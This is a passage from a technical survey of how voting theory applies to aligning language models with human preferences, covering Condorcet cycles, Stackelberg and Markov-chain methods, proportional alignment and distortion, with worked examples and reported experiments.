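If one candidate beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), Best-of-Nash always returns it, as does any other Condorcet-consistent rule applied to the same matrix. These rules can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect strict Condorcet winners to be rare among possible texts, so they use the Smith set.

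Liu and colleagues, who proved the partition into successive groups, support this expectation with theorems about a panel of m annotators who each rank n responses. In the simplest case, *impartial culture*, each annotator independently picks one of the n! possible rankings with equal probability. In the more general *Luce model*, every response has a positive weight. Each annotator fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. Liu and colleagues assume that all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits.

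With three or more annotators, they prove that the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. The rate is 1/√n for three annotators, n^(−2/3) for five and 1/n for any even number. Since a cycle can lie below a winner, cycles can be nearly certain while winners are still fairly common.

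When annotators rank n responses uniformly at random, the probability that one response beats every other by majority vote falls as n grows. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, had already found the exact rate for any fixed odd number of annotators. With three annotators, the probability is about 2.78/√n, a result May first obtained in 1971. This is roughly 35 per cent for 64 responses, 9 per cent for 1,000 and 3 per cent for 10,000.

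To see where the square root comes from, suppose each annotator gives every response an independent random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the lowest number first. A rival beats a response with numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ if at least two annotators give the rival a lower number. When the three numbers are small, the probability of this is about x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. The response is likely to beat all n − 1 rivals only if this sum is no more than about 1/n, which typically means that all three numbers are around 1/√n or less. The probability of that is of order n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that some response beats all others is of order n^(−1/2).

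Liu and colleagues checked their rate with a million simulated panels for each setting. They used three to six annotators and 100 to 400 responses, and gave one response up to 1.65 times the weight of each of the others. They then estimated how often this response wins. The results matched the predicted rate, which for three annotators falls as n^(−3/2). Because the simulation draws its panels from the Luce model, it confirms the mathematics but doesn't test whether the model is realistic.

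Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, study the size of the Smith set when rankings are uniformly random. For a fixed odd number of annotators, the probability that the Smith set contains every response approaches one as the number of responses, n, grows. Small Smith sets with more than one member are much rarer than Condorcet winners. With three annotators, the probability of exactly three members falls as n^(−3/2). In such a population, with enough responses, on most prompts no response is pairwise dominated. But 64 responses are still far from the limit, since a Condorcet winner exists about a third of the time. A Condorcet loser is equally common, because reversing every ranking turns a winner into a loser.

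### Why one experiment found winners so often

In the experiments with 64 candidates, Hosseini and colleagues found that the Borda winner beat every other candidate under the preference model in 73.8 per cent of samples. At least that share of samples therefore had a Condorcet winner, more than twice the 35 per cent for three annotators with random rankings. The true share may be higher, because the Borda rule doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner.

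Part of the explanation is that the theorems describe small panels, whereas a preference model estimates the shares of a whole population. This difference matters a great deal in the Luce model, where the share of the population that prefers y to z is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If the weights all differ, the population therefore has no cycles, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem appear because a few annotators are a noisy sample of that population. The theorem is good evidence that small panels will produce cycles over long lists of responses, but not that cycles are common in the population's preference matrix.

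Real responses also differ in quality in ways that most people recognise, so a winner should be more likely than under random rankings. Sauermann makes this point about friends choosing a holiday rental. She also shows that the probability of a winner depends heavily on the population. For three annotators and 64 options, it ranges from 100 per cent, if everyone agrees, down to 4.6 per cent, if each person starts at a random point on one fixed circular list and ranks the options in order from there.

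Because the weights are bounded, even a strong favourite faces more rivals of roughly comparable quality as n grows, so its chance of winning tends to zero. The theorem for the Luce model gives no useful upper limit at 64 or 65 responses. With three annotators, equal weights and 65 responses, the first term of the bound alone exceeds 300,000, while a probability can't exceed 1.

Finally, the 73.8 per cent figure describes a learned preference model, and people's preferences may conflict more than the model's do. A network that compares responses mainly by an internal quality score will seldom produce cycles, even if the population's preferences contain them. It could also produce cycles that are absent from people's preferences.

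The Borda rule scored almost as well as Best-of-Nash because the two return the same response in at least 73.8 per cent of samples. If this share holds on every dataset, the whole difference in their scores comes from the remaining samples, at most about 26 per cent. In those samples, Best-of-Nash would lead by an average of at least 4 points on TL;DR, 3 on HelpSteer2 and 12 on UltraFeedback, though each number is based on very few prompts.

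### Cycles in human judgments

There is little direct evidence of how often people's majority preferences among responses form cycles. To find a cycle among three responses, researchers need enough judgments on all three pairs to identify each majority. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt and one judgment per pair. Full rankings by several people, like those in the Habermas Machine data, would let researchers count cycles in small groups.

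*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analyses 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The conversations cover 20 models, with about 174 votes per pair of models on average. The resulting rankings mostly agree with the site's own ratings, but a method based on maximal lotteries revealed a cycle among three models (gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b). A cycle of narrow majorities could be due to chance, because with 174 votes a true majority of 52 per cent would appear as a minority about 30 per cent of the time. The cycle is also among models compared over many different prompts, so it doesn't show how often people's preferences among responses to one prompt are cyclic.

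Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of cyclic preferences in real data. They also estimate that about 6 per cent of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three options produce a cycle. This benchmark treats every division as equally likely, so it doesn't measure how often cycles occur among real people.

### Cycles in the judgments of language models

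Researchers have measured cycles more often in language models that act as judges. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) counts such cases for Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and varies the order of the responses so that position doesn't create false cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that a plain count doesn't distinguish a judge that gives A a 49 per cent chance against C from one that gives it no chance. It therefore adds a graded measure of how far the three judgments depart from a consistent order.

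Many of the cycles seem to come from close comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes language models' pairwise preferences as frequently intransitive, and cites earlier work that found more cycles among items of similar quality. *ELSPR* (2025) also attributes cycles to similar quality, as well as to responses differing in style along several dimensions. If a judge prefers whichever response is better on two dimensions out of three, its verdicts can form a cycle, just as majority votes among three people can.

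Some cycles remain after researchers account for noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies models' own choices, including whom to sacrifice in moral dilemmas. In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Departures from a single order were statistically significant (p < 0.01) for every combination of model and dataset, after controls for sampling noise, option order and prompt wording. A single model can therefore have cyclic preferences, but the test doesn't measure how common they are. Making these choices is also a different task from judging which of two responses is better.

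A count of cyclic triples also doesn't measure how often the choice of rule matters. In the test matrix, only one of the ten triples is cyclic, yet there is no Condorcet winner. In the earlier four-response example from Liu and colleagues, one triple in four is cyclic, but the fourth response beats the other three. A sample of 64 responses contains 41,664 triples, so it will almost always include some cycles even if only one triple in a thousand is cyclic. The cycles that matter for Best-of-Nash are those among the strongest candidates, which are likely to differ little in quality.

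## Stackelberg and Markov-chain methods

In Nash learning, the two policies choose their responses simultaneously. Two newer methods use the same preference matrix but produce responses in sequence, each depending on the one before. One is a game in which the players take turns. The other is a random process that repeatedly replaces a response with one that people tend to prefer.

### A Leader and a Follower

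Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train two policies. The *Leader*, π, reads the prompt and gives a response y. The *Follower*, ω, reads both the prompt and y, then gives its own response z. The Leader earns P(y≻z), which the Follower tries to make as small as possible. Each has its own reference policy and KL penalty, so for one prompt the objective is

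max_π min_ω Σ_y π(y) [ Σ_z ω(z|y) P(y≻z) + τ_F KL(ω(·|y) ‖ ω_ref(·|y)) ] − τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Games in which one player commits first are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In the usual version, the second player knows the first player's policy but not the choice that policy produces. With that rule and no penalties, this game would have the same solution for the Leader as Nash learning. But here the Follower sees the actual response and can pick the best reply to it, so randomising no longer protects the Leader. Without penalties, the Leader's best choice is the response with the highest worst-case win rate:

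max_y min_z P(y≻z)

Voting theorists call this the minimax or Simpson–Kramer rule. On the test matrix, D has the best worst case of any single response (0.48, against 0.40 for A, B and C), so the Leader always gives this pairwise dominated response. If we remove E, D becomes the Condorcet loser, but its worst case is still 0.48 and the Leader still chooses it. The Bradley–Terry fit, by contrast, never gives a Condorcet loser the top reward.

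Under this rule, the Leader always gives a Condorcet winner if there is one. The Follower can copy the Leader's response and tie, so no response has a worst case above one half. When there is a Condorcet winner, it reaches one half and every other response falls below it. If individuals rank responses consistently, the Leader also never gives a unanimously dominated response, because such a response has a worst case of zero, while any response that somebody ranks first has a positive one.

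Penalties don't remove the problem. Pásztor and colleagues show that the Follower's solution is

ω(z|y) ∝ ω_ref(z|y) exp(P(z≻y)/τ_F)

and that the Leader then faces an ordinary penalised reward problem. With uniform reference policies and both penalties equal to τ, the Leader gives D 21 per cent of the time at τ = 1, 28 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 99.7 per cent at τ = 0.01. Under Nash learning, by contrast, a small enough penalty excludes D. (In their proof, Pásztor and colleagues leave the Follower's penalty out of the Leader's reward, although the objective includes it. Leaving it out raises the middle figure to 29 per cent.)

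### Which response the user receives

The user first receives the Leader's response. If the user asks for another, the Follower reads the first response and writes a second. It can then keep responding to its own previous output. On the test matrix without penalties, the user therefore gets D first, then A, B or C, each of which beats D. Further responses follow the cycle from A to C to B and back to A.

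Pásztor and colleagues present this sequence as a way to serve individual users with a model trained on a whole population. With three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle, a user finds their favourite within three responses, whereas three independent draws from the Nash solution include it only 70 per cent of the time. In the population of 1,500 behind the test matrix, 95 per cent of people would see their first choice within four responses. Draws from the Nash solution would never include D, which 43 per cent rank first.

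The second response is not always a better choice for the population as a whole. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank the boiler answers X, Y, Z, 35 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, and 25 per cent rank them Z, X, Y. The Leader gives X, the first choice of the largest group. The Follower replies with Z, which 60 per cent of people prefer to X but which is the first choice of the smallest group.

The Follower does not always lead the user into the Smith set either. In the earlier example of six responses in two cycles, the majorities within each cycle are two to one, and every member of the first cycle beats every member of the second with 51 per cent. All six have a worst-case win rate of one third, so the Leader may start in the second, dominated cycle. The strongest reply to each response there is another member of the same cycle, so the Follower never leaves it, however many times the user asks.

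### Training and results

The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates both policies at once. The Leader takes a gradient step that raises the objective, and the Follower takes a step that lowers it, with a step size κ times as large. The known guarantee applies to the average of the policies over training, not the last one. For language models, a single network serves as both policies, and as the Follower it receives the first answer and an instruction to improve it.

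In the main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues treated each of the five attributes rated in HelpSteer2 as an annotator. They fitted a reward model to each attribute and defined P(y≻z) as the share of these models that score y above z. For verbosity and complexity, lower ratings counted as better. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps. The comparison methods were Nash-MD and RLOO, a form of RLHF. The table gives average preference shares, in per cent, under the same preference model.

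| | Original model | RLOO | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 73.4 | 61.3 | 50.3 |
| Follower, after reading the Leader's response | 80.0 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Follower, after reading the opponent's response | 80.3 | 66.5 | 60.0 |

The Follower also beat its own Leader, scoring 60.5 per cent. Pásztor and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the Follower can improve other models' answers. But it gains less than one percentage point from reading the response it has to beat. This suggests that it mostly writes better answers in general, whereas the Follower in the theory tailors its reply to the particular response.

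The experiment was also unlikely to reveal the Leader's tendency to choose responses that lose narrowly. With five annotators, the narrowest majority is three to two, so a dominated response could have a better worst case than the whole Smith set only if every member of the set lost some contest by at least four to one. Those defeats would form a cycle within the set. Such a cycle needs at least five responses, because each annotator with a consistent ranking must disagree with at least one verdict in it, and each verdict has at most one dissenter. A dominated response could more easily tie with the best members of the set. Cycles in general were common. When Pásztor and colleagues compared 20 responses to each validation prompt, 57 per cent of prompts had at least one.

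The Leader did worse with larger models. Against Nash-MD, its preference share was only 38 per cent when both started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 36 per cent with 3 billion parameters, while the Follower was about level with Nash-MD. At 1.5 billion parameters, setting κ to 1 raised the Leader's share against the original model to 85 per cent, but the Leader did this by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, which scores well on verbosity and complexity.

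Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model compares answers, they report that the win rate corrected for length rose from 8.8 per cent to 35.0 for the Leader and 44.6 for the Follower. A DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4. Without the correction, the DPO model led with 40.2 per cent, against 34.5 for the Follower. The Follower also got worse at following checkable instructions, scoring 61.9 per cent on the IFEval benchmark, compared with 67.5 for the starting model and 71.7 for the Leader.

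Other alignment methods use the names Leader and Follower for different players. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, in which the language model is the Leader and the reward model is the Follower. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the Follower again sees the Leader's response, but the payoff is the disagreement among five preference models. The worst-case rule above doesn't apply to either method.

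### Chains that end in the Smith set

A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the states are responses, and at each step the chain proposes a response y uniformly at random and moves from its current response z to y only if y beats z. Once the chain is in the Smith set, it can't leave, because anything that beats a member is also a member. If it starts outside, it eventually enters, because every member beats every response outside the set and has a fixed chance of being proposed. This holds however narrow the majorities are. On the test matrix, the chain spends a third of its time at each of A, B and C.

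The proof requires that the chain can propose every response that beats the current one. The unpenalised Follower doesn't meet this requirement because it only moves to the strongest reply, so it can get stuck in a dominated cycle.

If the chain instead moves to the proposed response with probability P(y≻z), it sometimes moves to a response that loses to the current one, and every response has a positive long-run share unless some preferences are unanimous. These shares form the *stationary distribution*, which another step of the chain leaves unchanged. On the test matrix, the shares are 21.0 per cent each for A, B and C, 25.5 for D and 11.4 for E. D has the largest share because when the chain is at E and D is proposed, it moves to D 95 per cent of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, each response's share is proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the RLHF solution for τ = 1 and a uniform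 reference policy.

### Markov chain from human feedback

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proposes a chain of the second kind, in which losing responses keep some probability. From a response z, the probability of moving to y is

K(z→y) = π_ref(y) exp(U(z,y)) / Z(z)

where U(z,y) is larger when more people prefer y to z, and Z(z) makes the probabilities sum to one. The process starts from the reference policy and applies K repeatedly. To match the penalised Nash game, we can set U(z,y) = (P(y≻z) − ½)/τ. K is then the same formula as the penalised Follower's solution, with π_ref as the Follower's reference, so this chain amounts to running the Follower again and again. As in the penalised Nash game, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps a positive probability, so the method is not Smith consistent for any τ above zero.

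By the main theorem, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it geometrically. Let N be the largest error in the best approximation of U(z,y) by a sum g(z) + f(y). Each step multiplies the distance from the stationary distribution by at most the smaller of N and 1 − exp(−2N). If N is zero, as for log-odds under the Bradley–Terry model, the next response doesn't depend on the current one and a single step reaches the RLHF solution. On the test matrix, N is 0.14/τ, so the bound is 0.14 at τ = 1 and 0.94 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, it is so close to 1 that the theorem guarantees almost no progress per step.

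A second result is that when N is small, the first step of both the chain and Nash learning is close to RLHF with a Borda score as the reward. From the second step on, both add the same correction for the part of the preferences that no reward can represent, and the remaining difference between them is much smaller than N. With a uniform reference policy, the stationary distribution on the test matrix is as follows, in per cent.

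| τ | A, B, C (each) | D | E | D under Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| 0.1 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 7.8 | 24.0 |
| 0.01 | 33.3 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 4.4 |

The two methods almost agree at τ = 1, as the theorem predicts. At τ = 0.01, the chain excludes D much more effectively. In the Nash game, D's win rate is only two percentage points below the average for A, B and C. In the chain, when the current response is A, D competes with C, whose win rate against A is 12 points higher than D's.

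### A favourite that the chain abandons

Stronger competition from particular replies can also make a method give the best response less often. Suppose a fourth answer, W, is added to the boiler answers X, Y and Z, whose three cyclic rankings are equally common. If 51 per cent of people rank W first and the rest rank it last, W is the Condorcet winner. The table shows the percentage of the time each method gives W, again with a uniform reference policy.

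| τ | Markov chain | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 0.1 | 16.6 | 26.9 |
| 0.01 | under 0.0001 | 47.5 |

At W, no reply is better than W itself, but X, Y and Z are nearly as good, so at τ = 0.01 the chain leaves W about half the time. From X, it nearly always moves to Z, because two thirds of people prefer Z to X and only 51 per cent prefer W to X. It then cycles among the dominated responses X, Y and Z and almost never returns to W. Each step roughly halves W's probability, so this happens quickly. Lowering τ makes the failure worse, whereas with Nash learning it makes W more frequent, until W is given almost always. The simple chain that moves to any proposed response that beats the current one would reach W and stay there.

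The same calculation applies to a user who keeps asking a penalised Follower for improvements. At this τ, the Leader would almost always start with W, but on the first request the Follower would replace it about half the time with an answer that most people like less.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* also studies how long a user waits for a satisfactory response. When three equal groups of users have preferences that form a cycle, independent draws take three responses on average to reach a user's favourite, while moving to the strongest reply each time takes two. Making the chain follow preferences slightly, instead of drawing independently, shortens the expected wait for a response whose average utility against the reference policy is positive. On the test matrix, the wait for D falls fastest and the wait for E grows.

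The paper's experiments are numerical simulations. In one, with 20 artificial responses and random preferences, the chain and Nash learning gave nearly the same distribution. The paper leaves training a language model this way and checking the method systematically against voting axioms to future work. To train one, a developer would first need a way to sample from K. The simplest way is to draw candidates from the reference policy and accept each with probability exp((P(y≻z) − 1)/τ). At τ = 0.1, this accepts a candidate that ties with the current response about once in 150 attempts, and at τ = 0.01 practically never.

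## Objectives that keep majority-losing responses on purpose

The methods discussed so far allow dominated responses because of a Borda score, a KL penalty or a worst-case rule. Other objectives keep these responses deliberately. Defenders of these objectives argue that majority rule can leave a large minority with nothing and that it ignores how strongly people feel.

Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer response M and 49 per cent prefer response N. Without a penalty, exact NLHF always gives M because M is the Condorcet winner, and RLHF always gives M because it has the higher Borda score. If two people in a hundred switched from M to N, both methods would always give N instead. Kim and colleagues object to the neglect of nearly half the population and to the abrupt change in output.

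If the model doesn't know who is asking, giving each response in proportion to its support satisfies fewer users on average than always giving the majority's choice. When 51 per cent of users prefer M and 49 per cent prefer N, a user gets the response they prefer with probability 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02 per cent, compared with 51 per cent under majority rule. With a 70 to 30 split, the figures are 58 and 70 per cent. The argument for proportional shares is therefore fairness between groups, since N's supporters sometimes get the response they prefer instead of never getting it.

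### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues group people by their first choice. Let w(y) be the share of the population that ranks y first. They want a policy π with four properties:

- *Monotonicity*: if y rises in people's rankings, its probability doesn't fall.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers x to y, the policy favours x.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: π(y) ≥ α·w(y) for every response, where α is positive and may depend on the population. Exact proportionality means α = 1.
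- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group with share w that misreports its rankings can't raise its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group that includes everyone could then make its favourite certain.

The Borda rule and NLHF both fail the two proportionality conditions, whatever the constants. NLHF also fails monotonicity. In one case, a larger majority for A over B lowered A's probability. Picking a person at random and giving their first choice meets all four conditions, but developers can't compute this rule from pairwise comparisons. For example, D could be the first choice of 43 or 48 per cent of people and the test matrix would be the same.

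Pairwise comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Anyone who ranks y first prefers y to every other response, so w(y) can't exceed any of the shares P(y≻z). The smallest of these shares, u(y), is an upper bound on w(y). It is also y's worst-case win rate, which the Leader in Stackelberg learning maximises. Kim and colleagues set each response's probability in proportion to this bound:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z)

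For the test matrix and the population of 1,500 people behind it, the figures in per cent are:

| | First choice of | Upper bound u | Probability under the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (each) | 17.3 | 40 | 23.1 |
| D | 43 | 48 | 27.7 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2.9 |

D is the most likely response, and E, the Condorcet loser, still has some probability. Since w(y) is at most u(y), every response gets at least 1/Σu times its group's share. Here that factor is 1/1.73, or 0.58. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the matrix without knowing the true groups. With only M and N, the bounds sum to one, so the method is exactly proportional. With many responses, the guarantee can be weak, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise preferences can ensure an α above 2/n for every population, where n is the number of responses.

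The same bounds limit manipulation. No matter how D's supporters rank the other responses, those responses' bounds sum to at least 57 per cent, because 57 per cent of people rank one of them first. D's probability therefore can't exceed 0.48/(0.48 + 0.57), or about 46 per cent. In general, a group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2.

The method gives no probability to a response if everyone prefers the same alternative to it, so it excludes X′, the misspelt copy in the boiler example. But adding harmless rewordings of one response can lower the probability of another. Suppose the list contains ten wordings of M, and people are evenly divided between any two of them. Each wording has a bound of 0.50, so N's probability falls from 49 to 9 per cent, even though just as many people want it.

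Proportionality also assumes that minority preferences deserve a share. Giving E 3 per cent of the time may be fair if E suits an unusual taste, but it is a defect if E contains a factual error that one person in twenty doesn't notice. The preference matrix can look the same in both cases.

### The trade-off with majority rule

No method can guarantee both proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency. With M and N, Condorcet consistency requires N's probability to be zero, while proportional alignment requires it to be positive. Smith consistency implies Condorcet consistency, so it conflicts with proportional alignment too.

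Kim and colleagues offer a compromise in which π(y) is proportional to u(y)·exp(βu(y)). At β = 0 this is the original method. As β grows, the policy approaches that of the Leader without penalties, which always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists but chooses D on the test matrix. D's probability on that matrix rises from 28 per cent at β = 0 to 47 per cent at β = 10 and over 99 per cent at β = 100.

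They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, sampling 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film 77.8 per cent of the time and NLHF's 77.1 per cent, but each gave some group's favourite no probability, so α was zero. The proportional policy won only 59.9 per cent of the time, with an α of 0.49. RLHF's small lead over NLHF is partly due to the measure, because RLHF picks the Borda winner, which by definition does best against a uniformly random opponent. When a single group misreported its preferences, its favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but less than 0.1 under the compromise with β = 1.

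They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three tasks. One task was to name a favourite colour, with 1,000 simulated people. The other two used a general instruction dataset, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The table shows win rates against the original model.

| Task | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
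| Colour | Proportional (β = 0) | 61.6% | 0.088 |
| | Compromise (β = 1) | 84.3% | 0.0003 |
| | DPO | 85.7% | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Proportional (β = 0) | 76.1% | 0.143 |
| | Compromise (β = 1) | 76.4% | 0.127 |
| | DPO | 77.0% | 0.132 |
| Style | Proportional (β = 0) | 84.0% | 0.501 |
| | Compromise (β = 1) | 85.3% | 0.364 |
| | DPO | 84.8% | 0.379 |

The trade-off is clear in the colour task, where the researchers could read each answer's probability directly from the model. In the other tasks, GPT-4.1 judged which group each response suited, which added noise. On the expertise task, DPO was almost as proportional as the method designed for proportionality.

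### Preference matching

A related goal is to make the trained policy equal to a chosen target distribution. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a natural target is

π\*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ_z exp(r(z))

The *preference-matching policy*, as Shi and colleagues call it, gives M 51 per cent of the time and N 49 per cent. They credit it to Xiao and colleagues, who reached it in 2024 with a small change to the RLHF objective. Ordinary RLHF also produces this policy if τ = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Unregularised NLHF can't, because under the Bradley–Terry model there is a Condorcet winner (barring ties), and NLHF gives that response every time.

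Shi and colleagues ask whether some other payoff could make π\* the solution of a two-policy game. The target π\* can be any policy that gives every response positive probability. The payoff for y against a different response z must be f(π\*(y)/π\*(z)), where f is smooth, and the payoff for any response against itself must be a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on π\* or on the number of responses, n.

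These restrictions reflect what developers can learn. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(y≻z) depends only on the ratio of the two target probabilities. The restricted payoffs therefore include every smooth function Ψ of the preference shares, but not payoffs that require knowing n or the sum in the formula for π\*. Shi and colleagues prove that no restricted payoff makes π\* the unique solution for every possible target.

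In outline:

1. If π\* is the only solution and gives every response positive probability, it must earn the same amount against every opposing response.
2. For this to hold for every target with five or more responses, f must have the form f(s) = a + b/s + c·log s. The proof shifts a little probability between two responses and compares the effects on the earnings against two others.
3. With such an f, π\* earns a constant, minus c·log π\*(z), plus (b(n − 1) + C − a)·π\*(z) against z. These earnings are equal for every z only if c = 0 and C = a − b(n − 1).
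4. Since C can't depend on n, b must be zero. Every payoff is then the same constant, so every policy is a solution.

If payoffs may depend on n, the number of possible responses, the game's solution can be exactly π\*. To achieve this, a response y can earn n − 1 against its own copy and lose P(z≻y)/P(y≻z) against any other response z. But developers seldom know how many responses a language model could produce. The theorem also covers only methods that solve a game with these payoffs, so developers can still calculate probabilities directly, as Kim and colleagues do.

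### Letting the user choose among several responses

Randomising between M and N satisfies about half the users because each user gets only one response. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that gives each user k responses and lets them pick a favourite. The model succeeds when the user likes at least one of the k responses at least as much as a rival's single response, so an identical response counts as a success. They seek a policy whose k independent responses succeed with high probability against every rival.

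With k responses, the best guaranteed success rate is k/(k+1), which is two thirds for two responses and 90 per cent for nine. No method can guarantee more in general, because if every ranking of a very long list of responses is equally common, a rival can give one that is almost never among the model's k. One user in k + 1 will then prefer the rival's response to all of the model's.

To reach this guarantee, Cai and Zheng use a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one response, and a player wins if the user strictly prefers its response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy π. Each player then wins with probability at most 1/(k+1), because the players are symmetric and at most one response can be strictly best. No player can win more often by switching to another policy, so k responses from π succeed against any rival policy with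 probability at least k/(k+1).

Equilibrium policies of the usual two-player game can do much worse when several attempts are allowed. NLHF always gives M, and k copies of M succeed against N only 51 per cent of the time, however large k is. A policy that is optimal for one response can therefore gain nothing from further attempts. In the three-player game for k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives M 50.5 per cent of the time, and two responses drawn from it succeed against either rival 87.5 per cent of the time.

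In the population of 1,500 behind the test matrix, an equilibrium for k = 2 chooses D 32 per cent of the time, A, B and C 22 per cent each, and E 2 per cent. Two responses drawn from it succeed at least 78 per cent of the time. Responses drawn from the NLHF policy succeed against D only 52 per cent of the time, because the other 48 per cent of people prefer D to all of A, B and C. Excluding the dominated responses is a mistake here, because the second response is most useful when it serves people whom the first didn't.

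The method requires the user to read several responses, unless the developer trains another model to choose for them. The preference matrix is also not enough to define the game for k above one, because the payoffs depend on how many people like a response best out of three or more. Cai and Zheng note that self-play with more than two players has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, but they prove that if a form of gradient ascent settles on one policy, that policy is an equilibrium.

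### How strongly people feel

Suppose the 51 per cent who prefer M value it at 0.6 and N at 0.5, while the 49 per cent who prefer N value M at 0 and N at 1. The average value is 0.31 for M and 0.75 for N. But if everyone always picks the response they value more, M wins by 51 to 49. The preference matrix would be the same if the majority felt strongly and the minority hardly cared, so a rule that uses only the matrix can't choose correctly in both cases.

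Real choices contain some information about intensity, because people choose less consistently when they hardly care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by giving each person a separate Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values y at u(y) and z at u(z) picks y with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). Here η measures how consistently people choose the response they value more, and is no longer a step size. At η = 10, M's supporters pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while N's supporters almost always pick N, so N wins with 63 per cent of the vote. M wins only if η is above about 39.

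Gölz and colleagues call their measure of lost welfare *distortion*. It is the best average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population where this ratio is highest. Their main results assume the following:

- Every person's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1.
- Everyone has the same η.
- Developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from one distribution that includes every response.
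- The data come from an unlimited number of randomly sampled people.
- There is a single prompt, and the policy can be any distribution over responses, unless a KL limit applies.

Under these assumptions, the distortion of NLHF is

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

The distortion of NLHF is about 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10, and approaches η/2 as η grows. If each person gives only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a lower value for every number of responses. If people give more comparisons, this limit still holds for every rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/n. The Borda winner, which RLHF and DPO select when trained without a penalty, has a distortion of at least about η for large η, twice the NLHF value, and at most the square of the NLHF value.

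### Why ignoring intensity can give the best worst case

NLHF never estimates how strongly people feel, yet no rule has a better worst case when each person gives one comparison. The proof starts with an inequality for any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(Lu − ℓv)

Here L = ¼ is the steepest slope of the logistic function, and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η is its average slope between 0 and η. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove the inequality by noting that, between 0 and η, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at 0 and above the straight line joining its endpoints. The tangent gives the inequality when u ≥ v, and the straight line gives it, by symmetry, when u < v.

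We can average the inequality over people and responses. Let W(π) be the average utility of a policy, and let π° be the policy with the highest average utility. Then

P(π ≻ π°) − ½ ≤ η(L·W(π) − ℓ·W(π°))

The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, including π°. The left side is therefore nonnegative, so W(π°)/W(π) is at most L/ℓ, which is the formula for NLHF's distortion. The same inequality limits what we lose by excluding a response, because if A beats D, the average utility of D is at most L/ℓ times that of A.

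Borda scores give a weaker result because the Borda winner only has to do well against the average response in the data. To compare it with π°, Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

The lower bound comes from a population whose comparisons don't show which response is best. Take η = 10. Suppose 4.8 per cent of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority almost always picks a, but the others choose almost at random, and every pair of responses splits evenly. Response a has about five times the average utility of any other, but the data would be the same if another response took its place. With one comparison per person, a rule can only guess which response has the highest average utility.

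If response a had slightly less support, it would be the Condorcet loser, but its average utility would still be nearly five times as high. A Smith-consistent method would then exclude the response with the highest average welfare. But a rule that favoured Condorcet losers would do much worse in a population where nobody valued those responses.

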